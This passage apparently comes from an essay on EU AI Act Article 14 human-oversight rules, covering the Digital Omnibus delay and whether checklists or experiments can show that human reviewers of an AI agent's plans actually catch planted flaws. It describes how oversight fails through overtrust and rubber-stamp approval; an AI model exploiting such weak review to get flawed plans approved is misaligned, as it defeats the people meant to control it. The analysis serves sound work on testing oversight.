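- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a new law, delayed them just before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law covers (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

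Article 14 doesn't specify what share of flaws overseers must catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect auditors to use checklists, experiments or both. An auditor using a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about the danger of overtrust and has a stop button. The storage company could answer yes to all three questions even if its reviewers approved every plan with a planted flaw. Training and a stop button enable reviewers to intervene, but a reviewer who hasn't noticed the protected records has no reason to do so.

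Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act splits responsibility for overreliance unevenly between the provider of a system and the organisation that uses it. The provider can put a warning on the approval screen, but the organisation decides who reviews the plans and how many they see in a day. Testing only the provider's software would therefore miss problems caused by how the organisation staffs its reviews.

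Langer and colleagues see drawbacks in both approaches. Checklists are efficient but can show compliance without showing that oversight works. Experiments test whether it works, but they are expensive and need expertise, and their results may not apply in other settings. It is also unclear how often to repeat them when the system or the staff change. The researchers suggest combining the two, for example by using a checklist first and running an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. That would save money, but reviewers could clearly pass the checklist and still miss every flaw. A company could instead plant a few flaws in its reviewers' normal work throughout the year, as airports do, and run a longer experiment only for a new agent or a new kind of plan.
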